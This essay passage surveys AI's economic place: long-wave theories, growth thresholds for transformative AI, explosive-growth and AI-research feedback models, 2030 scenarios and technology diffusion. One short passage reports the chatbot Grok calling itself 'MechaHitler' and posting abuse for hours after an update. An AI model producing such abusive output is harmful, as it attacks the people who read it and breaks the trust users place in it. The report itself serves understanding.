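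### Long waves

The Industrial Revolution may also be the wrong scale of comparison for AI. Some economists think growth since then has come in long waves, each lasting roughly half a century, and that the natural question is which wave AI belongs to.

In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev noticed that prices, interest rates and wages in several countries seemed to rise and fall over periods of about 50 years. In 1939, Joseph Schumpeter proposed that entrepreneurs cause these waves by introducing innovations in clusters, which drive a boom that fades once competitors have copied the innovations. Later writers kept the idea of innovation clusters but mostly set aside the price cycles. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recount, Robert Ayres identified five technological transformations since 1770. The long-wave theorist Carlota Perez also counts five, which she calls technological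 revolutions.

| Wave | Ayres | Perez |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1770–1800: from water power to coal | From the 1770s: machines and factories |
| 2 | 1825–1850: steam in textiles and railways | From the 1830s: steam, iron and railways |
| 3 | 1860–1900: steel, lighting, telephones, motors | From the 1870s: steel, electricity, heavy engineering |
| 4 | 1930–1950: synthetic materials and electronics | From the 1910s: oil, cars, mass production |
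| 5 | From about 1980: computers join telecommunications | From the 1970s: computers and communications |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term "production revolution" for the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the basis of the whole economy. A production revolution is bigger than a long wave and can contain several. Ayres, for example, treats his first two waves together as the first Industrial Revolution.

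*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, usually with a cheap input that every industry can use and a new infrastructure for transport or communication. In Perez's theory, each revolution has two halves, each lasting 20 to 30 years according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who has discussed the theory with her for twenty years. During *installation*, investors put large sums into the new technology, old industries suffer, and speculation ends in a crash. During *deployment*, governments write new rules, firms with long-term plans replace speculators, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Perez calls the better deployment periods golden ages.

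British railways fit this pattern well. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and its profits attracted imitators. By the mid-1840s people were buying shares in lines that nobody had started to build, and in 1846 alone Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts. A financial panic followed in 1847, and by 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value. But the track remained, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of it, including all the main routes. Trains ran 60 million miles a year at that point and 200 million by the mid-1870s.

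Crafts's figures match this pattern, although he was not testing Perez's theory. Between 1830 and 1850, while investors were paying for the network, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, nearly all of it from added equipment. Between 1850 and 1870, as the country learned to use the network, they added 0.26 points a year, more than half of it from running the railways more productively.

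### Three places for AI

Perez thinks AI is a late stage of the computer revolution. She calls it a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution in itself. AI depends on the internet and on powerful microprocessors, and all three belong to one long effort to mechanise mental work. Her favourite comparison is with plastics, which arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics had almost endless uses, entered every industry and destroyed the livelihoods of people who produced natural materials, but they belonged to a revolution already under way.

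The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column republished from the Financial Times, reports that she still saw AI as an extension of the fifth revolution and expected a financial crash. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said. She worried that this one might cause wider instability because global debt is more than three times the world's annual output. Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) applies her theory slightly differently, suggesting that AI could be the bridge between decades of disruption by the internet and a period in which people enjoy its benefits. That would require AI to make good use of all the data the internet has collected.

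Perez's argument from dependence is not very strong. She also says that electricity was part of the steel revolution because generators and cables needed cheap steel. But cars needed cheap steel too, and she gives them their own revolution. Her example of a technology that was *not* a revolution is synthetic materials, which Ayres counts as half of his fourth transformation. Every important technology depends on earlier ones, so we can't use dependence to decide where one wave ends and the next begins.

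Perez's definition is more useful because it directs attention to whether AI brings a new cheap input and a new infrastructure. Cheap machine reasoning and giant data centres could qualify, or they could be just more computing and more computers. Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* uses her framework and takes the first view, placing AI at the core of a new surge. The timing offers some support for this view, since FreedomLab's *Is a new technological revolution in the making?* (2018) argued that waves last about 50 years and that the next was due to become visible. Perez allows that AI might instead prepare the way for a sixth revolution, built on biotechnology and new materials, as early computers in the 1950s prepared the way for the fifth.

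The boldest claim is that AI belongs to a third production revolution, after farming and industry. Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev made a similar argument in 2017, in the work from which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone took the term "production revolution". They call the third one the Cybernetic Revolution and date its start to the 1950s. In their view, a production revolution starts with a burst of innovation, continues through decades of spread and improvement, and ends with a second burst that brings the new way of producing to maturity. They expected the last phase of the Cybernetic Revolution to begin in the 2030s or 2040s, led by medicine, and to rely on systems that regulate themselves with little human control.

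AI agents match "systems that regulate themselves" well, though they appeared earlier than the scheme predicts and made their first big advances in software and mathematics instead of medicine. The scheme is also compatible with much of what Perez says. AI could be the last phase of her computer age and still be part of a change as deep as industrialisation, just as railways were one wave within the Industrial Revolution.

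The main disagreement is about the size of AI's impact, which depends on whether AI removes a limit on the whole economy. Coal removed such a limit by letting production grow beyond the energy that muscles, wood, wind and water could supply. AI would do the same if it let production grow beyond the supply of skilled human thought. The comparison with plastics looks weakest here, because plastics did not help chemists discover the next plastic, whereas AI already does some of the work of AI research. If AI comes to do most of that work, and most other mental work, ranking it with plastics will look far too low. In 2026, AI still depends on people for too much of this work for anyone to say that the limit has gone.

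### Few cases and flexible dates

The main objection to long waves is that so few have occurred. Kondratiev had about two and a half to look at, and Perez has five, one of them unfinished. With so few cases and so many inventions to choose from, a historian can find a pattern that isn't there. Simon Kuznets raised similar doubts in his 1940 review of Schumpeter's book, asking why entrepreneurial talent should come in bursts 50 years apart.

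The dates are also flexible. Ayres and Perez start their fourth wave about 20 years apart, a large gap in a 50-year cycle. Ayres writes that coal had taken over from water power by 1800, but Crafts's figures show that water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines that year.

The computer age is the hardest case. An installation period that began in the 1970s should have ended around 2000, and that year's dot-com crash seemed to fit that schedule. In March 2002, the economist W. Brian Arthur wrote, in a passage quoted in Carlota Perez's *In the press*, that the golden age had yet to come. It had still not come after the much larger crash of 2008. Wladawsky-Berger asked Perez from time to time when deployment would begin, and she kept answering that the necessary financial correction had not happened yet. By 2022 she had published an essay on why installation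 had lasted so long, and her *Articles and Blogs* summarises it as giving six reasons, chiefly China and the separation of global finance from the real economy. It is hard to know what would count as the turning point if two crashes in a decade do not.

Perez's defenders can answer that she describes a mechanism and never promised a timetable. A crash leads to a golden age only if governments respond with new institutions, as they did with welfare states and new financial rules after the 1930s, and she thinks they have so far failed to do so for computers. This is a reasonable account of history, and it explains why the delay differs from one wave to the next. It is much less useful for forecasting, because any delay can be blamed on politics.

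The part about crashes has better support than the rest, because investment booms are far more common than technological revolutions. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, draw on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had a boom that required physical construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. AI resembles past busts in that outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction, but it differs in already having customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, but would have to grow by 64 per cent a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years.

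Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, is more pessimistic and sees record borrowing and soaring valuations as classic signs of a late-stage mania. Even if this is right, a crash would be weak evidence about AI's historical importance, since industries have fared very differently after crashes. British railway shares collapsed in the 1840s, but traffic more than tripled over the following decades. The American nuclear industry went through a bust in the 1970s and never grew as much as its investors had expected.

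## Economic growth thresholds for transformative AI

Some economists define transformative AI by how fast the economy grows once people are using it, because statisticians publish growth rates every quarter, while historians can argue for decades about when a wave of change began. These economists have proposed two main thresholds, which are far apart.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the lower threshold. It defines AI as transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average and keeps it there. That average has been about 1 per cent a year in the United States since the Second World War, so the threshold is about 3 to 5 per cent a year.

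Tom Davidson set the higher threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "explosive growth", which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the rate of recent decades. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, Davidson tentatively gave it a 30 per cent chance of happening this century, assuming somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI.

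Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 15 per cent | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | 14 times |

At 30 per cent, a child who started school at five would leave at 18 in an economy thirty times as large.

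The thresholds measure different things, so they need converting before they can be compared. When productivity rises, firms also invest in more equipment, so output per worker grows faster than productivity alone. In a standard growth model, output per worker grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by labour's share of income, which is about 0.6. The lower threshold therefore means that output per worker grows by roughly 5 to 8 per cent a year and doubles every 9 to 14 years. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978, but largely by moving people out of farming and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The richest countries could not copy technology from more advanced economies in this way.

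A threshold could also be based on the share of human work that AI can do. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, has suggested 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the work people did in 1800, and that people found other things to do. Karnofsky avoided the problem of changing jobs by using a fixed list of the jobs that existed in 2016. A threshold based on growth rates avoids it altogether.

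### The case for explosive growth

The argument that AI could cause growth of 30 per cent comes from fairly ordinary economics, though the figure sounds absurd to most people. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth had sped up over thousands of years because a larger population had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported a larger population. This loop broke when richer families started having fewer children. AI might restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers much more easily than into extra people.

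The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can replace people in nearly all the tasks they do for pay.
2. People can multiply AI workers far faster than the human workforce grows.
3. The extra output and research produce more and better AI.
4. No bottleneck stops the loop.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth when AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They consider such growth plausible but think high confidence in it would be a mistake. The models are fairly uncontroversial in this debate, and most of the disagreement is about whether their premises are true.

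### Replacing workers and copying them

AI is furthest from satisfying the premise about replacing labour. Even in AI research, which AI companies have a strong incentive to automate, agents still need people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the tasks that would take one of its researchers two to four hours, agents finished 46 per cent without help in October, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). Longer tasks are harder. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

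A sceptic can also say that this is the easy part of the economy to automate. An agent that writes software can't fix a roof or lift a patient out of bed. And people sometimes prefer a human even when a machine is better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but fans still pay to watch people play.

The usual reply is that none of these limits has to be permanent. A share that doubles in seven months can't tell us where it will stop, but it gives little reason to think it will stop at 46 per cent. AI researchers could also work on robots. The wish for human company is harder to engineer away, though it would have to account for a lot of spending to hold back the whole economy. I would not call this premise likely or unlikely without a date attached. -- 

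By 2030 it looks very unlikely to hold, and by 2100 it doesn't.

AI differs from human workers most in how quickly it can be copied. Training a new doctor takes more than a decade, while copying a model takes minutes if there are chips to run it on. The effect on growth depends on how quickly those chips and other machines pay for themselves. Suppose machines worth $100,000 do work worth $100,000 a year after repairs, and their owners spend 30 per cent of that on more machines. The stock of machines would grow by 30 per cent a year, and output would grow with it. If the machines produced only $20,000 a year and the owners reinvested the same share, growth would be 6 per cent.

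Today's AI workers may not be cheap enough for their number to keep growing quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. But list prices overstate what the AI costs OpenAI, and better software lets the same chips do more work. Continued fast growth therefore depends partly on whether AI can improve its own software.

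### AI that improves AI

OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work, according to Kahn. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that years of progress could then happen in months.

New ideas get harder to find over time. By one well-known estimate, keeping up Moore's Law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research works the same way, each improvement could lead to a smaller one, and the feedback loop would slow to a stop.

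Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* tests for acceleration by counting how many times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, better software lets it run proportionally more AI researchers, and their accumulated work takes 12 months to double. If software quality doubles exactly once in that time, the next doubling of the work also takes 12 months, because twice as many researchers have twice as much to do. If quality doubles 1.2 times, the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If it doubles 0.8 times, they take about 13.8 and 15.8 months.

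In the accelerating case, the intervals between doublings add up to less than eight years, no matter how many doublings one counts. Economists call this a singularity because the equations give an infinite result at a finite date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a singularity in a model means very fast growth up to a limit that the model leaves out.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the ratio of the two growth rates above one. But during that period, researchers were also getting more chips for their experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem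 that a lot of research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes three months to run, adding researchers won't shorten it. AI researchers could choose better experiments and run smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the software feedback loop to the rest of the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better software can help engineers design better chips, which then help with software research. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a 10 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 6 per cent through software research, 3 per cent through better chips and 2 per cent through larger budgets. That totals 11 per cent, so each round of improvement is bigger than the last. Without the larger budgets, the total would be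 9 per cent and the rounds would shrink.

They use "explosive" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising, which differs from Davidson's 2021 definition. Steady growth of 30 per cent a year would meet Davidson's definition but not theirs. Growth that rose from 2 per cent to 2.1 and then 2.2 could meet theirs for years before it met Davidson's.

In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. But full automation is a very strong assumption when agents fail at three-quarters of one important kind of coding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI itself thinks computing power and hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. More generally, World Commerce Review's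 *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

### Counting tasks

Economists who expect small effects usually start from a task-based model. In this model, the economy is a long list of tasks, such as reviewing contracts or laying bricks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. AI lowers the cost of some tasks. If the changes are small, the productivity gain is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

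Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this method in 2024. Acemoglu took about 20 per cent of work in the American economy to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years. This gives 4.6 per cent of tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by about 27 per cent, or a little over 14 per cent of total costs once equipment and buildings are included. The rest is multiplication:

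0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by about two-thirds of 1 per cent over a decade. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD give his estimate as about 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

The inputs are easier to dispute than the arithmetic. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since. If firms automated all the exposed tasks and saved 30 per cent of the total cost, the gain would be 6 per cent. The method also leaves out new products and anything AI might discover.

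Filippucci and colleagues applied a similar method to the G7 countries, multiplying the gain on each task by the share of tasks exposed and the share of firms using AI seriously. They assumed a 30 per cent gain and modelled AI spreading as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at the speed of computers and the internet. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software. The top of the American range would roughly match the computer boom of the 1990s but would not triple productivity growth.

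### When half the work is free

Multiplying shares by savings stops working when the savings are huge, because the tasks AI can't do then matter more. In farming, for example, about 40 per cent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Farms became much more productive, but people didn't want to eat twenty times as much, so they spent the savings on other things. Further progress in farming now does little for the economy.

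The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of a task raises the relative amount people buy by only about 5 per cent, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this value, though it notes that estimates range from below one to above one.

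Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and no other inputs. Each worker does one unit of a different task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. At the start every amount is 1, so output is 1.

Now AI makes 50 of the tasks free and unlimited. One divided by an unlimited amount is zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. The 50 workers who did those tasks then move to the other 50 tasks, so each now has two workers. One divided by two is 0.5, and since half the tasks count as zero, the average falls to 0.25 and output rises to 4.

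If a share s of tasks becomes free and workers can move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by at most 1/(1 − s)². Automating 10 per cent of tasks therefore raises output by less than a quarter, while automating 90 per cent raises it up to a hundredfold and 99 per cent up to ten thousandfold. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. With half of tasks free, it is about 2.5 times at an elasticity of 0.25 and 16 times at 0.75, and there is no limit at an elasticity of one or above.

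This is a serious objection to explosive growth, but it limits how far output can rise, not how fast. If AI took over half of all tasks in five years, a fourfold rise in output would mean growth of about 32 per cent a year. Growth would then fall back. To keep it at 30 per cent, AI would have to keep reducing the share of tasks left to people by about 12 per cent a year. If people still did half the tasks, that would mean automating another 6 per cent of all tasks in the next year. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

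The example also favors AI by leaving out land, energy and minerals, and by assuming that a worker who loses an office job can start laying bricks the next day.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, divides American workers into the 62 per cent in cognitive occupations, such as managers, teachers and office staff, and everyone else, including builders and cooks. Only the first group does work that AI can affect. People who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones, and many find it hard to change occupation.

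The model starts from mid-2026. The authors estimate that AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks at that point and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. They make three sets of assumptions about 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
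| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
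| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The productivity results use the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, multiplying labour's 0.6 share of costs by 0.30 of tasks, 0.40 of that work and a saving of 0.45 (in logarithms) gives about 0.032, or 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in equipment, which makes the capital stock 14 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

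The extreme scenario meets one of the two growth thresholds, provided its productivity growth lasts. Productivity grows at about seven times its usual rate, well above what Brynjolfsson and colleagues require, but GDP grows at half the rate Davidson required. The substantial scenario meets neither threshold, although its growth of 5.4 per cent would exceed that of the best year of the dot-com boom.

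In the extreme scenario, output is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost the same because their share of income has fallen by a quarter. Owners of capital receive 81 per cent more. Builders and cooks do well because their labour has become scarce, while cognitive workers lose jobs and pay. The authors calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' income. They add that no new technology has previously led to a transfer on this scale.

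Some of these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI if investors can add capital fairly easily, but 9.2 per cent lower if they find it much harder. The model also leaves out robots, financial crises and catastrophic risks, and it stops at 2030 largely because robots could matter a lot after that.

The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial scenario's middle position does not make it a central forecast. They say that nobody can yet rule out any of the three, and that most of the difference between them appears after 2027. Anthropic sells AI, and the estimate of how many tasks AI can affect comes from records of how people use its model, Claude.

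### Why research adds so little in the model

In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 per cent to the stock of ideas by 2030. This seems to directly contradict Davidson and colleagues, who get a singularity in six years. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers.

The difference comes from what the models allow. In the scenarios paper, the research budget is a share of GDP that AI doesn't change, so when AI makes the economy a third larger, research gets only about a third more resources. Because ideas also become harder to find, that increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 per cent, and this would take decades. Most importantly, the new ideas don't improve AI itself. How good AI becomes is an assumption, which must already include any effect of AI research on AI.

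The small number is not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the model could not have produced one. The authors acknowledge this and call their estimate of the effect of research a likely lower bound. The model does show that AI could cause very fast growth for a few years by doing a lot of existing work, without any explosion in research.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the researchers also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find work in a new occupation. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. Opinion on harder tasks was split. For example, 39 per cent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent said it never would.

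The model used each person's answers to estimate AI's effect on GDP. The median result was GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030 than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 per cent, so there was a great deal of disagreement around the median. The respondents did not predict these GDP figures themselves, and many people who expect AI to save a third of the time on a task have probably never considered what that implies for GDP. The economic results cover only the 3,259 respondents who answered all five questions.

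### Watching the wrong number

Some people think economic growth is a poor indicator of transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that the most important moment is when people lose the ability to change how AI will shape their future. That moment could come before world economic growth speeds up.

The atomic bomb shows how a technology could be transformative without much effect on measured output. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, well under 1 per cent of American output in those years. Nobody studying output in July 1945 could have learned that war was about to change. A company that fully automated AI research might likewise keep its best system for its own use. National accounts would include the chips and electricity it bought, but not its lead over everyone else.

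Output can also fail to reflect changes that have already happened. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return instead of paying an accountant is better off, but GDP falls by the accountant's fee. Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their model.

The best reply is that a growth threshold was never meant to be an alarm. If world output started doubling every three years, nobody could sensibly deny that a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was happening, so the threshold works well as confirmation. But slow growth doesn't show that nothing important has changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to accept this. They write in their draft that no single indicator marks a sharp boundary, and they suggest following many, including computing power, AI's abilities, wages and labour's share of income, with human welfare as the ultimate concern.

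The share of research tasks that agents can finish alone is probably a more useful early warning than GDP. It doubled between March and October 2026, while the effects on the wider economy remained small. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what to measure and when to publish it, whereas government statisticians release GDP every quarter regardless of the results.

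## How fast a technology spreads through society

How fast a technology spreads can matter as much as the size of its final effect. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers who each stay for 40 years, so about 2,500 retire each year. If a new machine removes all the jobs over 50 years, 2,000 disappear each year, and for the first few decades employers can avoid layoffs by not replacing everyone who retires. If it removes them over 10 years, 10,000 disappear each year, and about 7,500 people a year have to find other work.

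Speed also affects whether a technology's effect is noticeable in growth figures. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* reports that mechanised farming eventually raised American GDP by 8 per cent, although only 4 per cent of farms had a tractor by 1920. A gain of that size adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth if it takes fifty years, and nearly 0.8 points if it takes ten.

When a technology spreads slowly, schools, courts and legislators have time to learn from the first users' mistakes. The delay also harms people who may have to wait until year fifty for a better medicine they could have had in year ten.

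### How factories adopted electricity

In the 1980s, computers failed to show up clearly in growth figures, which economists called the productivity paradox. Paul David replied in 1990 that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. The microprocessor was then about as old as the light bulb had been in 1900. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting by the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery.

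A steam factory had one huge engine. According to History News Network, owners stacked the production line on several floors around it, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some energy, but work moved through the building as before. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports almost no measurable productivity gain from this swap. Other owners used several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft.

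The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. This allowed the new layouts that led to Ford's assembly line. It also removed the heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and an owner could stop one machine without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) follows this change from 1880 to 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment.

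Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by 1920. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that productivity in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War and attributes this to the new kind of factory. The speedup came about forty years after the first power stations opened.

Much of the delay was sensible. An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to knock it down, so the new layouts spread first in growing industries that needed new buildings. Architects also had to learn how to design these factories, and managers how to run them. An insurance company in 2026 may be at the same stage as the early buyers of motors if its staff use AI to write reports faster but the same four managers still approve each one.

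David's comparison held up well at first. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, a few years after the paper appeared, but the surge lasted only about a decade. Electricity and computers both took a long time to raise productivity, which is a reason to expect a delay with AI, but two cases are too few to tell how long it will last.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can exaggerate the delay before a new technology raises productivity. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work and retrain its staff, and national accounts mostly don't count this effort as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this omission leads statistics to understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

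Imagine a company with 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods to redesign how the company works. In the third year, all 100 make goods again, and the new methods make each of them 10 per cent more productive.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| Redesign work, which statisticians don't count | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
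| Everything produced | $10 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the second year, although the company produced as much value as before. In the third year it rises by 22 per cent, although output really rose by 10 per cent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Even the 10 per cent slightly overstates the third year's productivity gain, because some of that output came from the redesign, an asset the company had already paid for.

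Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted the American figures for hidden investment in computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. They inferred the size of that investment partly from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm that has reorganised well. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate would be too high.

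The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse for poor results, because the company's second year would have looked exactly the same if its redesign had failed. A better sign of a coming boom would be that the firms that reorganised first had begun to outperform their competitors.

### AI as normal technology

In an April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the history of slow adoption to AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which they describe as their median outcome without giving probabilities. They also use "normal" to recommend that people treat AI as a tool they can and should control.

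The argument builds on the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which happen at different speeds. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides diffusion into what individuals have to learn and how organisations and laws have to change. The second is harder because many people have to agree on the changes. Its example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

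Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. The evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of them rely on statistical methods that are decades old. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence at length before criticizing it. Institutions have reason to be careful. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

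Even successful adoption may achieve less than people expect, because AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't causing delays. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the court has more to read.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the sepsis tool is the wrong example. A hospital had to buy that kind of software, connect it to its systems and train people to use it. A doctor can ask a chatbot on a phone whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems, without involving the hospital. Factory owners had no comparable way to adopt electricity. The group also argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer briefly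 took it down, and millions of people resumed using it afterward.

The argument about access is good, but the evidence about use is weaker. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys must have asked very different questions or reached very different doctors. Until the gap is explained, neither figure is a safe basis for judging how far AI has changed medicine.

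OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show that people can have access to a technology and rarely use it. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to think. The guide treats the low figure as support for slow diffusion, which it is, but the later rise suggests that diffusion can also speed up quickly, since one product release removed a barrier that users had not overcome by themselves in almost a year.

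AI might also help with its own adoption. It can already convert old records, write training material and draft applications to regulators. AI Futures Project expects that much more capable systems could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. Even in programming, people are still often the obstacle. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, first covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. Companies could let AI review it too, but only if they trust the AI enough to accept responsibility for the errors it misses.

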